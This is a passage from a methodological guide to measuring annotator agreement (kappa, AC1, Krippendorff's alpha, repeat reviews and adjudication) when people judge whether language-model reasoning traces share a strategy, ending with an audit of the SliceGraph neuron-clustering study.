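|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 71% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 69% | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Kappa falls to 0.13 in the last row although the annotators and their error rates are the same. Defenders of kappa reply that it should behave this way. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues' remark that high reliability is very difficult to achieve in a very homogeneous population. When only one pair in 20 shares a strategy, most of the "same" verdicts are mistakes, and two annotators' mistakes rarely coincide.

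For strategy comparisons, researchers want to know whether annotators can separate pairs that share a strategy from the rest, and kappa is usually closer to measuring this. AC1 is closer to raw agreement. Computing both and then picking the better-looking score makes the result less informative. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends choosing the main measure in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the label frequencies and at least one alternative measure.

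They also suggest looking at agreement on each label separately, which is the clearest way to describe the 36 pairs. Ana and Ben gave 68 "same" verdicts between them, of which 64 (94%) matched the other annotator's verdict, but none of their four "different" verdicts did. If that isn't enough to judge the annotators by, they need more pairs whose traces follow different strategies, since no coefficient can replace the missing cases.

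### Several annotators and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa requires the same two annotators throughout. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators, different people on different pairs, and missing labels:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study. Lee and colleagues had 17 annotators supply two labels per pair, a design that suits alpha better than Cohen's kappa. Sun and colleagues chose alpha because their sample was small, the number of annotators varied from pair to pair, and their labels had an order.

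*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language annotation, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators, unordered labels and complete data. That is nearly true when both annotators use the labels at similar rates. When one is stricter, the measures differ, because alpha calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels and kappa calculates it from each annotator's own label frequencies. Suppose Ana calls 70 of 100 pairs "same" and Ben calls only 30 "same", all of them among Ana's 70. They agree on 60 pairs. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, which gives a kappa of 0.31. With pooled labels, chance agreement is 50%, which gives an alpha of 0.20. Alpha is more useful here because a difference in strictness makes it harder to replace one annotator with another.

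Alpha can also give partial credit on an ordered scale, such as Sun and colleagues' "same", "partially different" and "substantially different". The simplest way is to score these 2, 1 and 0 and square the difference between two ratings. *PrivDev* (2026) expresses the same idea as a weight, calculated by dividing the difference by the full range, squaring the result and subtracting it from 1. Ratings one step apart then get three quarters of full credit, and ratings at opposite ends get none.

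For example, suppose Ana and Ben rate 30 pairs on this scale and disagree on eight. Across their 60 ratings, each label appears 20 times.

| The eight disagreements | Agreement | Alpha, unordered | Alpha, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between neighbouring steps | 73% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| All between "same" and "substantially different" | 73% | 0.61 | 0.21 |

In the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha, the distance between two labels depends on how often annotators used them and any labels in between. Adding up the uses of every label from one to the other, subtracting half the combined uses of the two end labels, and squaring the result gives the distance. With 40 ratings of "same", 40 of "partially different" and 20 of "substantially different", the distances before squaring are 40 between the first two labels, 30 between the last two and 70 between the extremes. A disagreement between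 "same" and "partially different" therefore counts 33% as much as one between the extremes, and a disagreement between "partially different" and "substantially different" counts 18% as much.

Sun and colleagues' ordinal alphas were 0.41 for the English-Chinese pairs and 0.58 for the English-Spanish pairs. Ordinal alpha gives partial credit for close ratings. Without that credit, a reader couldn't tell whether annotators had mostly differed by one step or had interpreted the traces quite differently.

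Ordered scales also have a prevalence problem. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated the output of three models on several dimensions, including the coherence of the justifications. For coherence, alpha was −0.04 although 92% of the paired scores were within one point. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across the dimensions. The team attributes the low alphas mainly to the narrow range of scores. This is plausible, but annotators who gave everything a good score without noticing the differences would produce similar numbers.

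### How to count "uncertain"

How researchers count "uncertain" answers affects agreement as well as the share of "same" verdicts. Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 pairs, choosing one of three answers for each.

| | Ben: same | Ben: different | Ben: uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: same | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Ana: different | 4 | 24 | 2 | 30 |
| Ana: uncertain | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 52 | 34 | 14 | 100 |

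The decisive rate excludes "uncertain" answers. Ana's decisive rate for "same" is 50/80 = 62.5%, and Ben's is 52/86 = 60.5%. The raw rate keeps all 100 pairs and counts "uncertain" as a negative, which gives 50% for Ana and 52% for Ben. Ana therefore has a higher decisive rate than Ben but a lower raw rate.

When a team tests a grouping method, the raw rate gives a conservative estimate only for within-group pairs, where the team hopes for many "same" verdicts. For across-group pairs, it makes the method look better, so the conservative choice is to count "uncertain" as "same".

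The treatment of "uncertain" makes an even larger difference to agreement.

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Pairs counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third label | 100 | 70% | 0.51 |
| The same as "different" | 100 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Leave out any pair with an "uncertain" | 72 | 89% | 0.77 |

Leaving out 28 pairs raises kappa from 0.51 to 0.77, although no verdict changed. The annotators determined which pairs were left out by answering "uncertain", presumably on the hard ones. Someone who answered "uncertain" to everything except near-copies would look almost perfectly reliable. With two annotators, coding "uncertain" as a missing label in Krippendorff's alpha has the same effect, because a pair with only one remaining label drops out of the calculation. A study that reports agreement on decisive pairs should therefore also report how many pairs it left out, and preferably the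 whole table.

### Pairs that are not independent

The interval from 0.42 to 0.78 assumed 80 independent pairs. Pairs from the same problem usually aren't independent, because strategies are easier to tell apart in some problems than in others. Pairs that share a run are even less independent, because a muddled trace from that run makes both pairs hard to judge. An annotator's earlier verdicts also limit later ones. Once an annotator has decided that run 1 matches run 2 and run 2 matches run 3, the verdict on runs 1 and 3 is nearly settled. Ten runs of the tower problem form 45 pairs, but those pairs contain only ten solutions.

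How much Lee and colleagues' 80% can tell us depends on where their 16 disagreements fall among the 20 problems, each of which supplied four pairs. These are approximate 95% intervals, with chance agreement fixed at 50%:

| Where the 16 disagreements fall | Interval for agreement | Interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All four pairs of four problems | 62% to 98% | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| Anywhere, regardless of problem | 71% to 89% | 0.42 to 0.78 |
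| One pair in each of 16 problems | 76% to 84% | 0.51 to 0.69 |

If the disagreements are concentrated in a few problems, the study is effectively a sample of 20 problems, and its interval is twice as wide as the one the usual formula gives. Real data probably fall between the first two rows, because hard problems tend to produce several disagreements each.

Researchers can handle this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The resampling has to be by problem:

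1. Draw 20 problems at random from the 20 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the pairs from each drawn problem, and take them again each time the problem reappears.
3. Compute kappa, or whatever measure the study reports.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Sun and colleagues resampled by question 2,000 times for their average similarity scores, keeping each question's 21 language pairs together. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 resamples by problem for many of their main figures. Resampling by problem also accounts for pairs that share a run, since both runs in a pair always come from the same problem. With only a handful of problems, the resamples draw on too few cases and the interval tends to be too narrow. The interval also doesn't show how much the result would change with other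 annotators.

The same caution applies to the slots Yang and colleagues used to check their strategy families, because a coder who overlooked one solution could have got several of a problem's slots wrong.

Repeated pairs are an extreme case of dependence. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) compared an automatic score with mathematicians' majority verdicts on which of two formal proofs took the less standard route. The mathematicians' file had 100 entries but only 76 distinct pairs, because 12 hand-picked pairs appeared three times each to check consistency. The score matched the majority on 11 of the 12 hand-picked pairs and 42 of the other 64, or 70% overall. Counting every repeat as a new pair would have raised this to 75%, because the hand-picked pairs, which were easier, would have counted three times.

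### Correcting a correlation for noisy ratings

When researchers compare annotators' ratings with a similarity score, noise in the ratings weakens the correlation. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between pairs. If the rest is random error, the correlation with error-free ratings would be about

observed correlation / √reliability.

Sun and colleagues applied this correction to the correlations between their annotators' ratings and structural similarity, dividing each correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For English-Spanish, the reliability was 0.81, and the correction raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.49. For English-Chinese, the reliability was 0.61, and the correlation rose from 0.371 to about 0.47. The gap between the two language pairs shrank from 0.07 to 0.02, so much of the original gap may have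 come from noisier ratings of the English-Chinese pairs.

These reliabilities are higher than the alphas of 0.58 and 0.41 because the correlations used the average of several people's ratings, in which individual errors partly cancel. By a standard formula, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rating. If r is 0.58, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.81. Using the alphas instead would have raised both correlations too far, to 0.58.

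The correction doesn't add evidence. It scales the 95% interval for English-Spanish along with the estimate, from 0.23–0.62 to 0.26–0.69, and the interval should be wider still because the reliability is also an estimate. A score that is unrelated to the ratings remains so after correction, and holistic similarity stays at 0.03. The correction also doesn't remove bias that the annotators share. If trace length swayed all of them, their ratings would agree, and the formula would count the bias as reliable variation. Sun and colleagues sensibly kept the uncorrected figures as their main result.

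### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale's categories of agreement as poor at 0 or below, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

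The labels suggest more precision than most studies have. The interval for Ana and Ben's first 80 pairs runs from moderate to substantial. Leaving out their uncertain pairs raises their agreement from moderate to substantial. Agreement between the two annotators with fixed error rates drops from moderate to slight as pairs with a shared strategy become rarer. If applied to AC1, the scale would rate agreement on Ana and Ben's 36 pairs as almost perfect, though they never agreed on a "different" verdict. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the labels for AC1.

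Agreement on similar tasks is a better standard of comparison. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement between people in 14 text-annotation studies. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where it was above 0.4, and 0.28 in the other seven. By that standard, Sun and colleagues' 0.41 and 0.58 are ordinary for people interpreting texts. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their labels and in how often each label applies.

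James's guide similarly advises researchers to choose a measure that fits the type of label, the number of annotators and any missing answers, and to report it with an interval and an account of where the annotators disagreed. James also cites a survey of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues, who found that many papers report kappa-type figures without considering label imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise. For strategy comparisons, publishing the table of verdicts for each problem would solve most of these difficulties, because readers could compute whichever measure they prefer.

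James adds that agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but not that they are measuring the right thing. Under a rubric where annotators answer "different" whenever one trace is twice as long as the other, agreement would be nearly perfect by every measure here. But they would label a terse casework solution and a wordy one "different" even though both use the same strategy.

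## Repeating the review and adding other annotators

Two annotators may disagree about a pair because they have different ideas of what a strategy is, or because one of them was undecided or careless that day. One round of verdicts can't show which, so researchers can have the same annotator judge the pairs again (a repeat review) and have other people judge them too (a cross-annotator wave).

Repeat reviews are rare. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

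### Running a repeat review

The annotator has to answer the same question again without help from the first answer.

1. Take all the pairs, or a random sample of them. A sample of difficult pairs would make the annotator look less consistent than they are.
2. Wait, ideally for two weeks or more.
3. Put the pairs in a new random order.
4. Swap the two traces, so that trace A becomes trace B.
5. Hide the first answers and give no feedback on them.
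6. Keep the rubric and the form unchanged. If the first pass exposed a flaw in the rubric, leave it in for now, or the results will mix the annotator's changes with the researcher's.
7. Match the two verdicts on each pair by its code and count how many agree.

Swapping every pair has a small drawback, because a changed verdict could then be due to the swap. If the researcher swaps a random half instead, more changed verdicts among the swapped pairs than among the unswapped ones would suggest that the side a trace appears on affects the verdict.

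The right waiting period is uncertain. Most of the 56 papers repeated items within one session, and 15 gave too little information to work out the interval. Two of the 56 tested the interval's effect. Li and colleagues (2010), who studied how annotators match words between a sentence and its translation, tried one week, two weeks and a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) tried intervals from a few minutes to a few days. In both studies, annotators became less consistent as the interval grew. This could be due to fading memory or a slow change in the annotators' standards.

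In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on five-point scales. Each person rated three of their pairs again, with the sides swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated ratings on each scale, 16 matched exactly for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none moved by more than one point. Because the gap was short, some people may have remembered their first rating.

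Qiu and colleagues also included pairs of identical responses, and 46 of the 48 ratings for these pairs were the maximum. A pair pack for strategies can do the same, because an annotator who answers "different" when a trace is paired with itself probably isn't reading.

### How consistent annotators are

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then label them again two weeks later. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, which is close to the 74.5% that Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found for hate speech. A few careless people can't explain the low self-agreement, because every individual's figure was between 67.5% and 81.5%. However, the team chose items that had caused disagreement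 before, so a random sample would probably give higher figures.

Self-agreement can be much higher. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one annotator corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents. When a phrase recurred weeks or months later, the annotator made the same decision at least 99% of the time. The paper calls this an upper bound, since repeated phrases are the easiest to treat consistently, and notes that another annotator might still have decided differently.

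It can also be much lower, even for an expert. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, although the expert had devised them. The labels had no written definitions, which probably made them harder to apply consistently.

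If the same is true of strategies, an annotator might find the same turning point in a trace each time but name it differently. An annotator who only judges whether two traces share a strategy doesn't have to name anything, but still has to decide how much difference to allow.

Self-agreement reflects memory and changes in the annotator's standard as well as carefulness. Memory raises it, because an annotator who recognises an unusual pair may repeat the old verdict without judging again. A changed standard lowers it, as when an annotator notices after forty pairs of tower solutions that the matching and the casework are closely related, and starts to call them the same. The new verdicts may be better than the old ones, but they count as inconsistent in the repeat review.

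The direction of the changes helps show whether the annotator's standard has shifted. Random slips should turn "same" into "different" about as often as the reverse. If 18 of 100 verdicts change and 15 of those go from "different" to "same", random slips are an unlikely explanation, because they would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The test misses shifts that cancel out, such as when the annotator becomes stricter about the order of steps but more lenient about reformulations.

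*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* gives a possible example of annotators changing their standard. Two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Both may have moved towards a common standard, but the choice of texts could also explain the result. The texts fell into groups by how far the first scores had differed, including one with gaps of more than 50 points. If the team picked texts on that basis, the sample contained unusually many first-round errors, which would lower the correlations with the old scores even if nobody's standard had changed.

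Practice can also change an annotator's standards. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured this effect by having people label the same texts before and after the main task. A repeat review done after weeks of other annotation will partly measure the effect of practice.

### Running a cross-annotator wave

A cross-annotator wave needs more preparation, because the annotators have to learn the same rubric without learning each other's answers.

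1. Train everyone on the rubric, with worked examples.
2. Give everyone the same calibration set, a small set of pairs that are not in the pack. Each person labels it alone. They then compare answers, and the researcher clarifies the rubric where it caused disagreements.
3. Fix the rubric.
4. Have each person judge the pack in separate sessions, without discussing any pair until everyone has finished.
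5. Calculate agreement from these answers. Leave out the calibration set, since the discussion has already aligned the answers.
6. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, and store the settled labels separately.

*Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), an early study of strategies in model responses, used much of this procedure. Five models each answered 12 logic problems about coloured marbles five times, which gave 300 responses. Two students with annotation experience learned a set of strategies that psychologists had found in people, such as assuming that a certain marble is in the box and following the consequences, or building a chain of if-then statements. The students labelled practice examples independently, resolved ambiguities, and began the main task only when both felt confident.

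They then independently marked every strategy they found in each response and reached an overall kappa of 0.98. This includes easy labels, such as whether the final answer was correct, but the kappas for the strategies alone still average 0.97. The lowest was 0.79, for a rare strategy in one model's responses. A single disagreement would produce that value if one student found two cases among the model's 60 responses and the other found the same two and one more.

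That is far above the average kappa of 0.42 among d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's volunteers, who looked for changes of method. Training probably helped, but the task was also narrower, since the problems were all of one kind and the strategies have recognisable forms. Similar training might therefore not produce such high agreement on contest mathematics.

Mondorf and Plank also told the students to review each response twice to catch mistakes, but report no comparison between the two passes. The kappa therefore measures agreement between students who had checked their own work, and doesn't measure how consistent each student was.

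Telling annotators not to confer is not enough to keep them independent. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and about 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The annotators' standards may have drifted over time, or the later batches, which had longer gaps, may have been harder. Conferring would also produce near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within a minute. Researchers can at least use timestamps to look for such patterns.

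A reviewer's prior knowledge can also weaken independence. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled records of AI agents working on software. The second had not seen the first reviewer's labels, but had seen earlier summary results and some of the calibration examples. The paper discloses this, so readers can take it into account.

### Separating noise from different standards

A simple model shows what the two checks reveal together. Suppose each annotator has a stable opinion on every pair, "same" or "different", but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. On a repeat review, the two answers match if the annotator gives their real opinion both times or the opposite both times:

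self-agreement = 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

Two annotators who share an opinion also match 82% of the time. If their opinions differ, they match only when exactly one of them gives the wrong answer, which happens 18% of the time. If their opinions differ on a share d of the pairs, then

agreement between them = 0.82(1 − d) + 0.18d = 0.82 − 0.64d.

If they agree on 70% of pairs, d is 0.12 / 0.64, or about 19%. For any self-agreement S and agreement between annotators A,

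d = (S − A) / (2S − 1).

The same 70% can therefore have very different causes.

| Self-agreement | Answers that contradict the annotator's own opinion | Pairs on which opinions differ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18% | 0% |
| 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 82% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 5% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% |

There is no real difference of opinion in the top row for a clearer definition to resolve. More careful annotators would not help in the bottom row.

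Two of Abercrombie and colleagues' tasks had only two labels, so the model fits them fairly well. For offensive language, self-agreement was 74.4% and agreement between annotators was 68.3%. The model implies that annotators gave a label that contradicted their own opinion about 15% of the time, and that two annotators had different opinions on about one item in eight. Even if their opinions had been identical, their labels would have differed on about a quarter of the items.

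The model makes several assumptions:

- Both annotators contradict themselves equally often, whichever opinion they hold.
- Their slips are independent of each other and of their earlier slips.
- Their opinions don't change between passes.

Memory and changed standards both violate these assumptions, but they shift the estimate of d in opposite directions. If annotators remember and repeat their answers on a quarter of the pairs, self-agreement rises from 82% to 86.5%, and the estimate rises from 19% to 23%. If they instead change their opinion on a tenth of the pairs between passes, self-agreement falls to about 76%, and the estimate falls to 11%.

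Slips probably also cluster on borderline pairs. In the extreme case, annotators toss a coin on 36% of the pairs and never slip on the rest, which again gives a self-agreement of 82%. If they agree with each other on 70% of all pairs, their opinions differ on 12% of all pairs, or 19% of the pairs on which they have an opinion. The formula's result is therefore still correct if it is read as a share of only those pairs.

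Small samples are a bigger practical problem. If 40 repeated pairs give a self-agreement of 82%, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 94%. With agreement between annotators fixed at 70%, that interval allows any d from 0 to 27%.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest a similar reading without the formula. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, this suggests they hold different but possibly legitimate views. If both kinds of agreement are low, this suggests ambiguous items or poor work. To test this, they had two experts classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and found no detectable relation between these classifications and the agreement figures. The experts' own kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, so their classifications may have been too unreliable for a fair test.

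### The same order or a new order for each annotator

If both annotators judge the pairs in the same random order, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did, they have judged the same number of pairs and are equally tired when they reach each one. If one annotator then calls more pairs "same" than the other, the order can't be the reason. But the order can affect both annotators in the same way, which can inflate their agreement.

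Suppose that in the model, besides the 10% of random slips, any given order reverses an annotator's verdict on 5% of the pairs, and a new order affects different pairs. Two people with identical opinions would then agree on 82% of pairs if they were given the same order, but on only 76% if they were given different ones.

A repeat review uses a new order, so its self-agreement would be 76% too. If the cross-annotator wave then gave everyone the same order, people whose opinions differed on a tenth of the pairs would also agree on about 76%. The matching figures would hide the real difference in their opinions.

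Giving each annotator a new order is therefore the better default when a study compares the two checks. Giving them all the same order makes more sense if the main aim is to learn which annotator is stricter. With four annotators, a researcher can give one order to two people and its reverse to the other two. If people with the same order agree noticeably more often than people with opposite orders, the order probably affected their verdicts.

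### Settling disagreements

Many studies need one label per pair, so someone has to adjudicate the disagreements. Lee and colleagues did this themselves. Researchers who write a definition know best what they meant by it, but they also know which result they hope for. If they adjudicate, they should at least do so without seeing the group labels or scores.

Yang and colleagues had their coders discuss disagreements. Discussion is a good way to uncover misreadings, such as a missed change of method near the end of a trace. It is less useful when two people understand the solutions but disagree about what counts as the same strategy, because the more confident or senior person may simply prevail.

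A majority vote avoids this pressure. If three annotators share an opinion and each independently slips 10% of the time, their majority is wrong on only 2.8% of pairs. Two annotators and a third who reads only the disputed pairs achieve the same result, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The third person should still get some undisputed pairs, so that reading only borderline cases doesn't shift their standard. An even number of voters, like d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's six, needs a rule for ties.

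Majority voting removes occasional mistakes, but it doesn't resolve differences in the annotators' standards. If two of the three annotators think the hybrid solution to the tower problem is casework, the majority label depends on who happened to take part. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for keeping the different labels in such cases, since several answers can be plausible and the variation is informative. Sun and colleagues did something similar by averaging their annotators' ratings. Averaging works well for calculating a correlation, but not for counting strategies, which requires a decision on each pair.

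Repeat reviews can help choose between these methods. In the example with 10% slips and 70% agreement, a disagreement on the first pass has a 51% chance of being a real difference of opinion rather than the result of a slip. If both annotators repeat their verdicts on a second pass, that chance rises to 90%. A reasonable rule is to keep both labels for pairs with repeated disagreements and use a vote for the rest.

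An adjudicated label, however it was produced, is not another independent observation, because it depends on the labels it settles. Suppose two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs and someone adjudicates the other 30. With only two possible answers, the adjudicator must side with one annotator each time, so the annotators will match the final labels on 85 pairs on average, even if the adjudicator tosses a coin. Reporting this as 85% accuracy would only restate the 70% agreement. Counting the adjudicator as a third annotator would be misleading for the same reason, since it would raise average agreement from 70% to 80%.

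Agreement should therefore be calculated from the original labels, as in *CUA-SWE*. Its adjudication covered 110 fields on which the reviewers differed and changed the first reviewer's label in only 17. The first reviewer may have been right about most of the rest, but an adjudicator who treats one set of labels as the default will also tend to keep it. Hiding from the adjudicator who gave which label would reduce this risk.

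### Expertise, separate groups and later batches

Annotators need enough mathematics to follow the traces, but expertise does not guarantee agreement. Someone who has never seen a generating function may call it a new strategy for the tower problem, while a mathematician can see that it encodes the casework. The mathematician may also notice the link between the matching and the casework, and call them the same strategy even though the rubric treats them as different. Experts need the calibration set as much as beginners do. If annotators' backgrounds vary, the researcher should check whether disagreements correlate with background.

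Separate groups of annotators need to rate some of the same pairs, such as Sun and colleagues' anchor pairs, so that researchers can compare their standards. Alternatively, assignments can overlap, as they did when Qiu and colleagues had three of their eight annotators rate each pair.

Annotators who join later cause the same difficulty. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined for the third round of labelling, and agreement in that round was 39%, compared with 66% across all rounds. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three labelled the same items, these rates meant the new annotator could agree with the first returning annotator on at most 63% of items and with the second on at most 58%.

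A calibration set would probably have exposed the difference before the round began. A newcomer should also judge some pairs from earlier batches, and the returning annotators should judge some of those pairs again, so that the researcher can compare the new verdicts with the existing ones. Otherwise, if the share of "same" verdicts changes in the new batch, the researcher can't tell whether the model's strategies have changed or only the annotators' standards.

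## One audit in full: the SliceGraph study

In the SliceGraph study, Chen and colleagues took most of the precautions described so far, including blinding, a repeat review and a second annotator. They also published counts detailed enough to rebuild one annotator's table of verdicts.

### From 64 runs to process families

The study compares runs by their active neurons, the numbered units inside the model that have high values while it writes. In an earlier paper from the same group at Fudan University, *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that correct runs tended to share more active neurons with other runs than wrong runs did. For one small model, choosing the run that overlapped most with its closest neighbours gave the right answer on 85.0% of AIME problems, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote.

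That comparison used whole runs, so it could not show where two runs part. SliceGraph compares pieces of runs instead:

1. A model attempts one problem 64 times. With 318 mathematics and science problems and three small models, there are 954 combinations of problem and model, called cells.
2. The software cuts each trace into slices of 256 tokens and lists the most active neurons in each slice. It ignores how active they were.
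3. It compares slices by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 1,000 neurons with 600 in common have a similarity of 600 / 1,400 = 0.43.
4. It links two slices if each is among the six most similar to the other.
5. In the resulting network, it looks for regions: sets of at least three slices that would stay connected without any one of them. A region should correspond to a piece of reasoning that several runs share. The average cell has about 50.
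6. It lists the regions that each run visits, ignoring the order and any repeat visits, and measures how far these lists overlap.
7. It links correct runs whose lists overlap enough. Louvain, a standard clustering algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside and few between them, then sorts the runs into process families.

Step 6 weights each region by one divided by the share of runs that visit it, so rare regions count for more. Suppose every run of the tower problem visits the set-up region (weight 1), a quarter visit the matching region (weight 4), half visit the three-cases region (weight 2) and half visit the answer-checking region (weight 2). A run that visits only set-up and matching overlaps with a run that visits only set-up and three-cases by 1 / (1 + 4 + 2) = 0.14. That second run overlaps with one that also visits answer-checking by (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 2) = 0.60.

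The software links any two correct runs with an overlap of at least 0.05, so it would link all three of these runs. The clustering then determines whether the matching gets its own family.

### The claim and the pairs chosen to test it

Chen and colleagues found more than one family of correct runs in 85.5% of cells, and an average of 4.66 families per cell. Their main claim is that, averaged over cells, 76.6% of pairs of correct runs fall in different families (95% interval 75.6% to 77.5%). They call such pairs process isomers, after molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements.

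The narrow interval reflects only the choice of problems. The result also depends heavily on Louvain's resolution setting, which controls how finely it divides a network. The figure is 76.6% at the chosen setting of 1.0, but 36.5% at 0.5 and 91.5% at 2.0. Any method that sorted runs into five large groups of equal size would give about 80%, even if the groups were meaningless.

The number of families can't show that they are real either. When the team compressed the neuron lists to 50 numbers per slice, the average for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 5.14 families to 3.38. They conclude that compression loses real structure, but nobody knows how many families there should be, so it might equally remove spurious ones. The case that the families are strategies therefore depends largely on the annotators.

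The annotators' pairs came from eight cells, each with at least four families and a model success rate of 40% to 80%. The team drew two runs per family, 102 in all, which suggests about six families per cell, compared with the usual 4.66. If these cells were divided more finely than most, runs from different families would share a strategy more often than in a typical cell.

The team made 46 within-family and 31 across-family pairs from the 102 runs. The 77 pairs have 154 slots, so many runs appear in more than one pair and the pairs are not independent.

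For each pair, annotators said whether the two runs used the same high-level strategy, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a one-sentence reason. Under the instructions, "uncertain" applied only to runs that share a framework but carry it out "in materially different ways", so the label was closer in meaning to Sun and colleagues' "partially different" than to doubt.

Chen and colleagues describe the two annotators, A and B, as people outside the author team who have experience with mathematical reasoning and model traces. The paper explicitly calls the task human annotation, though its protocol mentions a blinded "prompt template" for the repeat review and an independent "session" for the second annotator. These terms are common in work with language models, but they could also mean a written form and a sitting. The paper doesn't describe how the team recruited the annotators.

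### Annotator A's verdicts

The paper gives A's across-family verdicts in full. For the 46 within-family pairs, it reports that A called 34 of the 36 decisive pairs the same, which leaves 10 as "uncertain".

| Pairs | Same | Different | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-family | 34 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| Across-family | 11 | 10 | 10 | 31 |
| All | 45 | 12 | 20 | 77 |

If the families matched strategies perfectly, A would call every within-family pair "same" and every across-family pair "different". The decisive rates, which leave out "uncertain" verdicts, are 34/36 (94.4%) for within-family pairs and 10/21 (47.6%) for across-family pairs. The raw rates, which count "uncertain" as a failure to match, are 34/46 (73.9%) and 10/31 (32.3%).

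A also called 52.4% of the decisive across-family pairs "same", so the 94.4% alone doesn't show that the families are informative. The evidence for that is the 42-point gap between the two figures. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in 3,000. They aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

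Cohen's kappa can treat the family labels as if they were a second annotator's verdicts. They match A's verdicts on 34 + 10 = 44 of the 57 decisive pairs, or 77.2%. The label frequencies alone would produce 57.6%, so

kappa = (0.772 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.46.

Counting "uncertain" as "different" lowers this to 0.38, and counting it as "same" lowers it to 0.31. By any of these measures, the families are related to what A considered a strategy but far from identical to it.

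A's table also allows a rough estimate of how many pairs in the main data use different strategies. In that data, 76.6% of pairs fall in different families and 23.4% in the same family. Reweighting A's verdicts to that mix gives 44% "same", 26% "different" and 30% "uncertain", so A would probably judge that only about a quarter of pairs clearly use different strategies. This assumes that the eight cells are typical, which is doubtful given how the team chose them.

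### The repeat review and the second annotator

When A judged the pairs again, its new verdicts matched its earlier ones with a kappa of 0.65. On across-family pairs alone, this kappa was 0.80, higher than the 0.74 between A and B on those pairs. The 0.65 and 0.74 aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of pairs.

Agreement over the whole pack was weaker. A and B agreed on 45 of the 55 pairs (81.8%) on which both were decisive. Chen and colleagues give no kappa for this figure, but they report that B's rate of "same" answers was within four percentage points of A's. If that also holds for these 55 pairs, chance agreement would be about 67% and kappa about 0.45. They also don't report how many within-family pairs B called the same, so the 94.4% comes from one annotator.

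The pair counts behind some of these figures are inconsistent with A's table, because a pair can be decisive in a comparison only if A gave a decisive verdict on it.

| Published figure | "Decisive" pairs in the paper | Most that A's table allows |
|---|---|---|
| A's self-agreement, kappa 0.65 | 76 | 57 |
| A and B, across-family pairs, kappa 0.74 | 30 | 21 |
| A and B, whole pack, 81.8% | 55 | 57 |

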